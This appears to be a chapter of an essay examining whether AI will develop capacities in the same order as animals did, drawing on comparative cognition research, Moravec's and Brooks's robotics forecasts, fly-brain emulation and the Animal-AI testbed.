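Honeybees can tell each other where food is, and rats sometimes pause at a fork in a maze and seem to imagine both routes before choosing. Nobody has found either capacity in the other species. Premise 3 of the animal-first argument is that capacities come in an order. If that order were a single line, an animal with a late capacity would have all the earlier ones, so no two species could each have a capacity that the other lacked.

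### Four kinds of order

One capacity can come before another in four senses: it may have evolved earlier, be necessary for the other, take fewer neurons, or be easier for engineers to build.

These orders often disagree. Mammals had hair long before bats evolved echolocation, but echolocation does not need hair, and dolphins echolocate with almost none. Language evolved late, yet engineers had programs that wrote fluent essays before they had robots that could reliably tidy a kitchen. The order of brain resources is the hardest to establish, because a living animal gives only an upper limit on the resources a capacity needs. Bees show that a million neurons are enough for path integration, but the minimum could be far lower.

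Premise 4 is that engineers will build capacities in the same order as evolution did. Only the dependence of later capacities on earlier ones could force them to. Engineers don't have to start from existing animals or produce an animal that can survive at every step, as evolution did. The order of capacities by the brain resources they require would matter to engineers only if computing power were the main obstacle and the capacities needed it in roughly the same proportions in machines as in brains.

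### Bennett's five breakthroughs

Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who also publishes on brain evolution, has proposed a sequence that combines evolution and dependence. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, argues that many changes to the brain at each stage made one new capability possible, which animals then used in many ways:

1. Steering, in the first animals with a left and a right side. The animal sorts stimuli into good and bad, and turns towards or away from them.
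2. Reinforcing, in early vertebrates. The animal learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, using prediction errors.
3. Simulating, in early mammals. The animal tries out actions in a world model before it moves.
4. Mentalizing, in early primates. The animal models minds, including its own.
5. Speaking, in early humans.

Bennett thinks each breakthrough needed the one before. To simulate a route, for example, a mammal needed a map it could move through in imagination and a reward system that could learn from imagined results. To say something useful, a person had to work out what the listener did not know.

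The companion paper *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (Bennett, 2021) sets three conditions for concluding that an ability emerged in the early members of a group. Diverse members of the group must have the ability and use related brain structures for it. Animals outside the group must lack it or produce it with unrelated structures. And it must have been useful to the group's earliest members.

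Bennett dates map-based navigation to early vertebrates. Fish, turtles and amphibians can all take new routes to places they know, and fish and turtles need their counterpart of the hippocampus to do it. Ants seem to lack the ability. An ant that has learned one path to food and a different path home gets lost if an experimenter puts it on the outward path while it is heading home. Early vertebrates probably lived in shallow water among large predators, where remembering a hiding place would have helped.

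Bennett also lists learning from omissions as a vertebrate ability. Suppose a light warns of a shock, and moving to the other side of the tank prevents the shock but leaves the light on. Fish learn to move, but crabs, ants and honeybees apparently do not, though they can learn to do something that switches the light off. Bennett's explanation is that an animal cannot notice a missing shock unless it knows when the shock was due. Honeybees have failed to distinguish delays of 15, 30, 60 and 120 seconds.

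The evidence for the third breakthrough is weaker. When a rat pauses at a difficult choice, cells in its hippocampus fire in the order they would if it ran along one route and then the other, which is good evidence that rats simulate. But Bennett knew of no published study that had looked outside mammals for this behaviour or for learning from what would have happened after a different choice, so both abilities may be much older than mammals. The claim that primates were first to plan for needs they do not yet feel has a similar weakness. Bennett knew of only one test that included other mammals, in which squirrel monkeys anticipated their future thirst and rats did not.

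### Five ways to organise a nervous system

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) object to sequences of capacities like Bennett's. Such lists tend to favour whatever makes humans special, and they make it hard to explain why a major step happened. Ordinary natural selection explains a new capacity that was useful at once, but it could not have favoured one that would help only distant descendants.

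Barron and colleagues instead order nervous systems by control flow, which is how information moves through a brain and how its parts coordinate. They describe five designs:

- decentralised, as in the hydra, whose nerve net has no brain;
- centralised, as in flatworms, where signals run mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the muscles;
- recurrent, as in insects, where signals also loop back to earlier stages;
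- laminated, as in vertebrates and octopuses, where several looping systems work in parallel on the same information;
- reflective, as in humans, who can represent and change their own control flow.

They explain each transition as a gain in efficiency. A loop, for example, lets a brain use the same neurons several times, where a one-way network would need extra layers. Loops may at first only have let animals do what they already did with fewer neurons. But signals in a loop can persist after a stimulus has gone, so the descendants of those animals could evolve working memory and learn about events separated in time.

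| Capacity | Where Bennett places it | Where Barron and colleagues place it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associative learning | First animals with a left and a right side | Simple forms in nerve nets |
| Navigating by a map | Early vertebrates | No particular design |
| Learning relations such as sameness | No particular stage | Recurrent brains, including insects' |
| Predicting the effects of one's own actions | Early mammals | Simple forms in recurrent brains, detailed ones in laminated brains |
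| Predicting what others will do | Early primates | Laminated brains |
| Language | Early humans | Reflective brains |

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Barron and colleagues accept reports of associative learning in sea anemones, which have no brain. Bennett found only one such report and says later studies did not replicate it.

The disagreement about prediction matters more for the animal-first hypothesis. If Bennett is right, a machine with a world model has passed the level of a fish or lizard. If Barron and colleagues are right, even a bee has a simple world model, so having one is little evidence of which animal a machine resembles. They also put birds and mammals in the same group, because they think the bird pallium works like the neocortex despite its different layout. Bennett traces only the human lineage and treats planning in birds as having evolved separately. Both sides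 can therefore agree that crows plan and still disagree about what a brain needs to plan.

Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Each transition depends on earlier ones, but a later design is not better for every animal. A nematode worm, for example, can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain.

Machines need not go through the same stages. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary computers already have the reflective design, the last of the five, because a program can rewrite its own instructions. Engineers therefore had this design decades before they had anything that could navigate like an insect.

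### Living species are not rungs

In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised their colleagues for arranging living animals on a scale from lower to higher, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. Dewey (2007) explains the mistake with the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats. Each species has been evolving separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression in which a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat, and a slightly cleverer cat like a monkey.

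A problem with Moravec's forecast of lizard-like, then mouse-like, then monkey-like robots is that a living lizard is not an early version of a mouse. Their lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split.

Gary Greenberg, a psychologist at Wichita State University, replied that the idea of improvement through evolution is still useful, and he defended a modified scale of "integrative levels" of increasing complexity. This scale is a reasonable way to classify kinds of organisation, and the five designs of Barron and colleagues could serve as its levels, but it does not mean that one living species is a stage on the way to another.

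The objection is much weaker against Bennett, who writes about our extinct ancestors. They lived one after another, so their abilities have a real historical order. But that order belongs to a single lineage, and a history of the octopus's ancestors would give a different list.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail went much further, arguing that no evidence showed non-human vertebrates to differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. When one species did worse than another, the cause could be a "contextual variable", such as poor eyesight, clumsy limbs or lack of hunger. If Macphail was right, ranking vertebrates by intelligence would give only two levels, one for humans and one for all the rest.

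Pigeons are the best example of how much the set-up can matter. For years, pigeons that had learned to match pictures to a sample did badly with new pictures, whereas monkeys did well. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, attribute the difference to two details of the training.

The first is the number of pictures. The sample can be any of *n* pictures, the wrong answer any of the other *n* − 1, and the right answer can be on the left or the right, so the number of possible displays is

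2*n*(*n* − 1)

With two pictures there are only four displays, and a pigeon can memorise which side to peck for each. With three there are twelve, so it is more likely to learn the general rule instead. A pigeon is also more likely to treat the sample as something to match if it has to peck it 20 times before the choices appear. Pigeons trained with three pictures and 20 pecks did as well on new pictures as monkeys trained with two pictures and a single response to the sample. Both groups failed the same harder version of the test.

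Honeybees learned to match after training with only two colours. This is more likely because their maze separated the sample from the choices, much as the 20 pecks did for the pigeons, than because bees rank above pigeons in cognitive ability.

Colombo and Scarf conclude that non-human vertebrates differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the task, but not in kind. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) report that most contributors to the collection they edited on Macphail's claim similarly accepted differences in degree, such as how quickly or flexibly a species solves a problem, but found none in kind.

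In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) make a stronger case for real differences. In one test, an experimenter hides food in a container, moves the container behind several screens, and then shows the animal that the container is empty. The animal has to work out that the food is behind one of the screens. Apes, corvids and parrots can do this, but four species of lemur succeed only when they can see the food as it moves.

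In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Bastos and Taylor argue that if unsuitable set-ups caused the failures, distantly related species should differ most, because their senses and habits are least alike. Yet apes perform like crows and unlike lemurs, their much closer relatives. This is good but not conclusive evidence against Macphail's hypothesis, since apes and crows might share some unmeasured advantage, such as patience with human experimenters. Bastos and Taylor concede that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because nobody can be sure of having found every contextual variable.

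Macphail's view that all vertebrates learn by the same general mechanisms supports premise 2 of the animal-first argument. But the more alike vertebrates are, the less room there is for the order in premise 3.

### Capacities that evolved more than once

If a later capacity depends on an earlier one, no animal or machine can have the later capacity without the earlier one. Convergent evolution helps test such claims because each separate origin of a capacity is another chance to find a counterexample.

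Insects may provide counterexamples to the order of Bennett's fourth and fifth breakthroughs, mentalizing and language. Bennett suggests that people may first have used language to tell each other about distant food, which would have required them to model what others knew. Honeybees report distant food by dancing, and nobody has shown that they model each other's knowledge. Bennett replies that the dance is reflexive, whereas people can talk about anything. This distinction is fair, but it means that mentalizing is at most necessary for flexible language, not for communicating about things out of sight.

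Bennett also says that learning motor skills by observation began in early primates, as a use of mentalizing. Yet bumblebees learned to open a two-step box from trained companions, probably by association. Bennett would not count this, because primates are supposed to understand the purpose of the movements they watch. But if the skill is defined to include understanding a purpose, then it requires mentalizing by definition. An engineer who wants robots to learn skills from each other could use the bees' method.

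When a capacity evolves several times alongside the same features, that can also be evidence that it depends on them. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) argue that consciousness evolved three times, in vertebrates, in arthropods, and in octopuses and their relatives. All three groups have elaborate senses, large regions for memory, and brains divided into connected modules. Mallatt and Feinberg take these similarities as a sign that there are few ways to build a conscious mind. They compare evolution to the design of drill bits for oil wells, where only two types are practical because few designs can cut through rock without wearing out.

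Three origins are weak evidence that a shared feature is necessary. If a feature were unnecessary but had an even chance of evolving in each group, all three groups would still have it one time in eight. Mallatt and Feinberg also chose the groups partly for their detailed sensory maps and advanced learning, so it is unsurprising that all three have good senses and memories.

### Strange intelligence

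Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale for machines, including the common picture in which AI moves from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities without ever being humanlike overall. They call this strange intelligence, in contrast to the familiar intelligence of beings that think as we do. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and an octopus is more familiar than an AI system, because octopuses, like humans, have to find food, mates and their way around.

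A made-up example shows why they consider any overall score arbitrary. Suppose a crow scores 8 out of 10 for finding hidden food and 1 for answering written questions, while a language model scores 2 and 9. If both tests count equally, the crow averages 4.5 and the model 5.5. If finding food counts three times as much, the crow averages 6.25 and the model 3.75. Neither weighting is the correct one, so there is no fact about which of the two is more intelligent overall.

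We should also expect strange intelligences to make mistakes that people would not. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network no longer recognises what is in it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the network never learned what the object was, but optical illusions fool people in a comparable way, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

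The argument against a single score is convincing, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. A system that does better than another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. The prediction about AI is less certain, because it assumes that machines will continue to work very differently from brains. The results so far fit that prediction. Language models that predict opponents well in games still lose track of furniture that someone has moved. A system with such uneven abilities is as unlikely to match a mouse or a crow as it is to match a person, which counts directly against the animal-first hypothesis.

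### Partial orders

The best defense of premise 3 is that capacities can be ordered without all fitting into a single sequence. Someone getting dressed has to put on socks before shoes and a shirt before a tie, but can start with either the socks or the shirt. Mathematicians call this a partial order. These two rules reduce the 24 possible sequences for the four items to six. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't apply to such rules, because a rule that one capacity requires another doesn't depend on an overall score.

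The firmest dependencies between capacities follow from what a task is, and they hold for bees, rats and robots alike. Path integration adds up movements, so it needs some estimate of direction and distance. Planning compares the results of possible actions, so it needs a model that predicts them.

Bennett points out that planning is easy to mistake for simpler learning. A mouse that has just eaten its fill of one food will press the lever for another. It might be predicting what each lever produces, or it might have learned separate values for each lever when hungry and when full. The second explanation fails for rats that press a lever less after its food has made them ill elsewhere, because they have never pressed the lever while averse to the food. Evidence of planning therefore has to come from situations where the animal has not already learned the value of each action.

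Other dependencies describe how brains happened to evolve, and machines need not follow them. Bennett says that simulating needed reinforcement learning first, but a car's navigation system plans routes with a map and a search procedure, without having learned from a reward. Bennett supports the link between mentalizing and language by noting that babies share attention with adults before they learn to speak. This is good evidence about how children learn words but weaker evidence about what language requires, since language models learned to write by predicting text.

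Premise 3 is false if it means that all capacities fall into a single order. Some capacities require others, but the well-supported chains of dependency are short and mostly connect abilities within navigation, learning or social behaviour. None of them implies that a machine must navigate like a mouse before it can write like a person, so premise 3 gives little support to premise 4.

| Claimed dependency | Support | Main reason |
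| --- | --- | --- |
| Path integration needs estimates of direction and distance | Strong | They are the quantities it adds up |
| Planning needs a world model | Strong | Without one, there are no predicted results to compare |
| Tracking what each rival has seen needs recognition of individuals | Strong | Otherwise there is no way to tell whose knowledge is whose |
| Learning from omissions needs a sense of time | Moderate | Fish have both, while honeybees and crabs seem to lack both |
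| Language needs mentalizing | Disputed | Babies share attention before they speak, but language models learned from text |
| Planning needs reinforcement learning | Weak | Route-planning programs work without it |
| Taking a new shortcut needs a map | Weak | Stored distances and directions can be enough |
| Learning a skill from others needs mentalizing | Weak | Bumblebees can probably do it by association |

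## Why machines were expected to pass through animal stages

Premise 4 of the animal-first argument is that engineers will build capacities in the order they appear in animals. Few capacities strictly require others, so engineers would follow that order only if something in their work pushed them towards it. Some researchers thought the growth of computing power would have this effect. Others thought that intelligence has to rest on perception and movement, or that anyone who copies brains has to start with small ones.

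### Moravec's arithmetic

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) based his forecast on the retina. He compared its circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer programs that did the same job. He estimated that a computer would need to perform a billion operations a second to keep up with a human retina, as many as a leading supercomputer could then perform. From this he extrapolated that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second.

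He set out the calculation more fully in an article from 2008, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. The retina handles about a million small regions of the image and makes about ten detections a second in each. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so the total is

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this circuitry, so it would need 75 trillion. Moravec rounded this up to 100 trillion, ten times his 1991 figure.

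A desktop computer in 1991 managed about a million operations a second, so it had to become ten million times as powerful to reach ten trillion. Moravec noted that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate the wait would be

20 × log(10,000,000) / log(1,000) = 20 × 7/3 ≈ 47 years

which gives a date of 2038. Because the growth is exponential, even a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by less than seven years. In Bertocchini's *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Moravec said that he had raised his estimate for the brain since 1988, but that computers had also begun to improve faster. His date for sufficient computing power had therefore moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025.

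*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". He predicted that $1,000 would buy about ten trillion operations a second by the 2030s.

The case for animal stages assumes that computers improve steadily and that ability depends on computing power, so machines would match small brains before large ones. Moravec converted brains into computing power by weight, and his later estimate was 50 billion instructions a second per gram. At that rate, a chimpanzee's 400-gram brain is equivalent to 20 trillion instructions a second, and the heaviest crow and parrot brains to only 1.25 trillion. But these birds do about as well as chimpanzees on many tests, so a machine's computing power is a poor guide to which animal it would resemble.

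Moravec also assumed that programmers would find the right software once they had the hardware. But he said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers had matched a whole brain.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected general-purpose robots to arrive in four generations, and he illustrated the first three with a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a kitchen. A first-generation robot follows a fixed program, so it keeps banging its elbow until its owner moves the robot or the manufacturer changes the software. A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, each scored for desirability. A "pain" program lowers the scores of whatever the robot did just before a collision, so the robot gradually learns to chop with the other hand.

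The third generation has a world model. The robot rehearses the meal many times in a simulated kitchen and learns from simulated collisions, so it can cook correctly the first time. The fourth generation adds a program that reasons about what is in the simulation.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots*, gave a different set of dates:

| Animal | What the robot can newly do | Moravec, 1991 | Moravec, 2000 | Scientific American | Instructions per second, 2008 estimate |
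| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard | Run fixed programs for many chores | 2000–2010 | 2020 | 2010 | 20 billion |
| Mouse or other mammal | Learn from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | 2030 | No date | 100 billion |
| Monkey | Rehearse actions in a world model | 2020–2030 | No date | No date | 5 trillion |
| Human | Reason and generalise | 2030–2040 | By mid-century | 2040 | 100 trillion |

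The date for the lizard-like robot slipped by at least ten years in the 2000 slides, then returned to 2010 in the Scientific American article, by then only two years away. The date for human-level robots also slipped, from the 2030s to mid-century, and then moved earlier, to 2040.

The capacities in the table do not match the animals well. Moravec's first-generation, lizard-like robot cannot learn from experience, but most real vertebrates probably can, and so can honeybees. The order of the second and third generations, trial-and-error learning before simulation, is more plausible, and Bennett later proposed the same order for the ancestors of humans.

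The slides also compare progress in robotics with evolution. By Moravec's figures, the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion about 550 million years ago, when many animal groups appeared, or about 37 times in all. Robot controllers were doubling in power every year or two, so the same number of doublings would take them between 37 and 73 years.

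Moravec compared past machines with living things to show that robots were already on this path. Elsie, a wheeled "tortoise" from 1950 that drove to a lighted hutch to recharge, had the intelligence of a bacterium. The Stanford Cart of 1980, which took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, performed like a slug. In 2000, robots that built three-dimensional maps were at the level of a guppy.

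One pairing shows a weakness in the scale. Shakey, a robot from around 1970 that reasoned about blocks, shares a level with the first animals that had nervous systems, which presumably could not. Moravec ranked the machines mainly by how well they perceived and moved, so he left out Shakey's reasoning, which was its strongest ability.

### Moravec's paradox

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers gave computers cameras and robot arms, but the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, while the robots did much worse than a six-month-old baby. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox.

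Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. He thought this was because sight and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000. People see so well that they do not notice how difficult it is, but they are bad enough at logic that a modest machine can compete with them.

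If reasoning is the easy part, engineers should achieve it early, as Moravec expected. He wrote that while roboticists worked up from reptile-level robots, the conventional AI industry would keep improving its reasoning programs, which would be "quite superhuman" after 40 years. Engineers would join these programs to robots only in the fourth generation of robots. Until then, the programs could not use camera data because there was too much of it and it was too noisy. The robot's simulator would solve this by supplying clear facts, such as the presence of a knife on the countertop.

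Moravec predicted animal stages only for machines that perceive and act. Under his forecast, a program could have superhuman reasoning but no animal skills years before any robot is as clever as a monkey. He would not have considered that program generally intelligent, because he thought it would lack common sense. One of his examples was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

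He expected common sense to come from a robot's model of its surroundings. He also mentioned Cyc, a project to write down by hand over a hundred million facts about everyday life. He did not foresee that a program could learn much of this knowledge from ordinary text, as language models later did. He listed neural networks among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s.

*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether Moravec thought human-level intelligence required a body, or only that robotics was the practical way to reach it. His 1991 essay supports the second reading, on which premise 4 was a prediction about which field would progress fastest. He wrote that he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, and he did not argue that other routes were impossible.

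### Brooks and the first three billion years

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), arguing that an intelligent system has to learn about the world through its own sensors and act on it through its own motors. He thought engineers who started with reasoning would end up with symbols that matched nothing the machine could sense.

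Brooks argued from the timing of evolution. By the dates he used, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, after 84% of the history of life had passed. Humans have existed in roughly their present form for 2.5 million years, or 0.07% of that history, and have had writing for less than 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and survive. Moravec reasoned similarly when he told Bertocchini that the later robot generations might take less than ten years each, because each corresponding stage of evolution had taken about half as long as the one before.

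Brooks considered whether the same dates might have another explanation, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged. In that case, AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. This was fair evidence about the robots of 1990, but it could not show that every later system would need a body first.

The time evolution took to produce an ability is also a doubtful measure of its difficulty. A step can take a long time because few animals would benefit from it, or because it depends on a lucky mutation. And if language is simple for any animal that can sense and move, it is odd that only one lineage developed it.

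Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which linked sensors to motors and worked without the layers above it. The first layer of Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, let it stand up, and the second let it walk without any sensing. Programmers then added layers, without having to change those that already worked, so that it could adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people by their body heat.

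Herbert, another of the robots, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Its parts did not send each other messages. One part drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. As a result, Herbert would also take a can that someone handed to it.

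These robots show that some useful behaviour needs little computing and no central plan. One of them, Toto, stored places in a way that Brooks compared to the rat hippocampus. But people designed every behaviour by hand, and Brooks's list of unsolved problems included automating that work and getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate. He did not explain which layers would lead from collecting cans to language. He predicted that engineers would have to begin at the level of simple animals, but gave little reason to think the same method would take them further.

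### Copying a fly

Moravec mentioned a third route, directly imitating nervous systems, but thought it would be very slow because examining a working brain is tedious. He added that new instruments might change this, as they since have for the fruit fly. Researchers have now mapped the fly's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, in both sexes.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how researchers made the first connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fly's brain. They stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The resulting map, from 2024, covers the 139,255 neurons of a female's brain. The male connectome followed in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons, and includes the nerve cord,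 which does the job of a spinal cord. According to 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), the male connectome took ten years and 44 person-years of corrections.

Startbase reports that Eon Systems, a company that wants to copy whole brains, plans to move from flies to mice and eventually to people. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. If correction work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a mouse would take more than 18,000 person-years, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Better software could greatly reduce this work, but small brains would still come first. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for the brain-copying route.

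A connectome is not yet a working brain. It records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take, or the electrical properties of each neuron. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in the simplest possible way. In their model, each neuron adds up its input, slowly loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The input to neuron *i* is roughly

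*g* · Σ *A*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of connections from neuron *j*, negative if *j* is inhibitory, and *s*ⱼ is 1 if *j* has just fired and 0 otherwise. All neurons have the same threshold, and the researchers set the single constant *g* by trial and error. Even so, the model reproduced parts of how a fly feeds and grooms.

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that a complete emulated brain produced several behaviours. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, and then eats.

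Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates the sensory neurons that match what the fly touches or tastes, and the model calculates the brain's response. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. These neurons set the fly's speed and direction, and Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers move the legs. Eon took them, with slight changes, from NeuroMechFly, an existing fly model in which they were already trained to imitate how real flies walk. Visual signals reach the brain model but barely affect what the fly does.

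Eon also says that its simulated fly largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. For the animal-first hypothesis, the lack of learning matters most, because a fly that cannot learn has almost no generality, however closely its wiring matches a real fly's.

The male fly connectome led to a burst of amateur projects. Within two days of its publication, a graduate student, Evan Smith, had used GPT-6 Astra to connect it to a fly in the video game Minecraft. Other people had it play Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations with public code and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber project admitted that the fly had overlearned one song and could not play others. In some projects, the behavior came mostly from a flexible network trained on top of the connectome, with little contribution from the fly's own wiring.

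Researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus presented a more careful model in November 2026. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that they linked each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and made similar links for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies. Activating these neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. This is good evidence that the model captures part of how a fly steers, though steering is a small part of what a fly can do.

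Success in copying fly brains may not carry over to mice. Mineault notes that fly brains are wired similarly across individuals, and that this wiring determines much of what flies do. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex, so a copy would depend more on the strengths of individual connections, which a connectome does not record.

Computing power is no longer the obstacle to simulating a brain as small as a fly's. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that runs at about one and a half times real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The remaining obstacle is missing information about the fly, which faster computers will not supply.

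### Counting the computation spent on learning

Moravec estimated the power needed to run a brain that already knows how to see. He did not count the computation that goes into learning, which for a modern AI system is enormous. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a measure that does. Cannell's claim is that the ability of the best brains and artificial networks tracks the total computation they have used in learning:

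*P* = *C* × *T*

where *C* is the number of operations in each step and *T* is the number of steps. For a honeybee, Cannell assumed a billion connections, each working 100 times a second, and a million seconds to reach maturity. That gives 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations. The same method gives about 10¹⁹ for a lizard, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person.

Cannell used the steady growth in developers' computing budgets to predict when AI would match each animal. AI would be about as capable as honeybees between 2012 and 2016, as ravens between 2016 and 2024, and as people between 2026 and 2032. The forecast is like Moravec's but based on training instead of running speed, and it allows a machine to pass through the animal stages without a body.

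The estimates for brains are rough. Cannell assumed that each connection carries 100 signals a second, which is close to the maximum, but put the average nearer to one. Using the average would lower every animal's total a hundredfold and move its date several years earlier.

A more serious objection is that equal computation does not guarantee equal skills. AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players, used about 50 times as much computation in training as a lizard does by this measure, but could only play Go. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about 15 times as much as a raven, but it was not trained to hide food from rivals, which ravens do. Cannell answers that a specialised system should be compared with the part of the brain that does the same job. The comparison then seems more reasonable for GPT-3, which used about a third of the computation that Cannell estimates for the language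 areas of a human brain.

But this answer removes most of the reason to expect machines to pass through animal stages. A developer with enough computation to train something like a raven can use it all on text instead, and will get a system with some human language skills and few of a raven's abilities. To get something like a raven, the developer would have to choose to give the system experience and goals like a raven's.

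## How AI systems compare with animals now

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI for problems that people can solve on paper. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whose company works on world models, replied that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. If both are right, engineers built a machine that reasons like an expert before one that copes with the world like a cat. Premise 4, that engineers will follow the order in which capacities appear in animals, would then be false.

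Wilson and LeCun can both be right. Wilson's claim leaves out everything that needs a body, while LeCun's cat, like a mouse, would fail any human-level definition of AGI. What robots can do matters only if AGI requires breadth in physical situations as well as over problems posed in text. If it does, a cat is a reasonable standard and Wilson's claim covers only part of what AGI requires.

Giving machines and animals the same tests can show which of a cat's or a rat's abilities the machines have. This is more useful than asking whether machines are "nearly as smart" as animals, because a machine can be ahead of an animal in one respect and behind it in another. For example, a robot might be able to explain photosynthesis, which a cat cannot do, but be unable to find a toy under a blanket, which a cat can.

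Wilson's side of the exchange is easy to support. AI systems have proved major mathematical theorems. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeeded about half the time on some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

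### The Animal-AI Environment

Researchers can test LeCun's side by giving machines the tests that psychologists give animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated laboratory for this purpose, a fenced square arena 40 units wide. The agent is a ball one unit wide that can move forwards and backwards and turn. It has one camera and senses its own speed.

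Experimenters set up the arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable boxes. Green and yellow balls stand for food and earn points. Red balls and red patches of floor take away points and end the attempt. The agent also loses points as time passes, so it has a reason to hurry.

Many of the tasks copy experiments on animals. One group tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe an example from a newer version of the arena:

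1. The agent starts in front of a wall, and the program holds it still. It loses no points while it waits.
2. A green ball drops down behind the wall and disappears from view.
3. The program releases the agent, which can now see no food.
4. The agent has to go round the wall and touch the ball before it has lost too many points.

An agent that only heads for green things has no target in step 3. It might still find the food by wandering, so researchers also look at where it searches. They can set up two walls, one too small to hide the food. An agent that remembers the food and understands how big it is should ignore the small wall. Chicks a few days old can do similar tasks.

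### From the 2019 competition to language models

The arena's first big test was a 2019 competition, which Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*. Sixty teams had four months to train agents for 900 tests they could not see in advance. They could practise in the arena with any arrangement of objects. Most teams used reinforcement learning.

The organisers also entered a simple program that did not learn. It compared the colours in the left and right halves of the picture and steered towards food. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in six of the twelve categories. The averages cover only the entries that beat the simple program overall.

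| Category | What the agent has to do | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y-mazes | Choose the better of two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Radial mazes | Collect food from several arms without going back | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Detours | Move away from food to get round a barrier | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where food must be from where it is not | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
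| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
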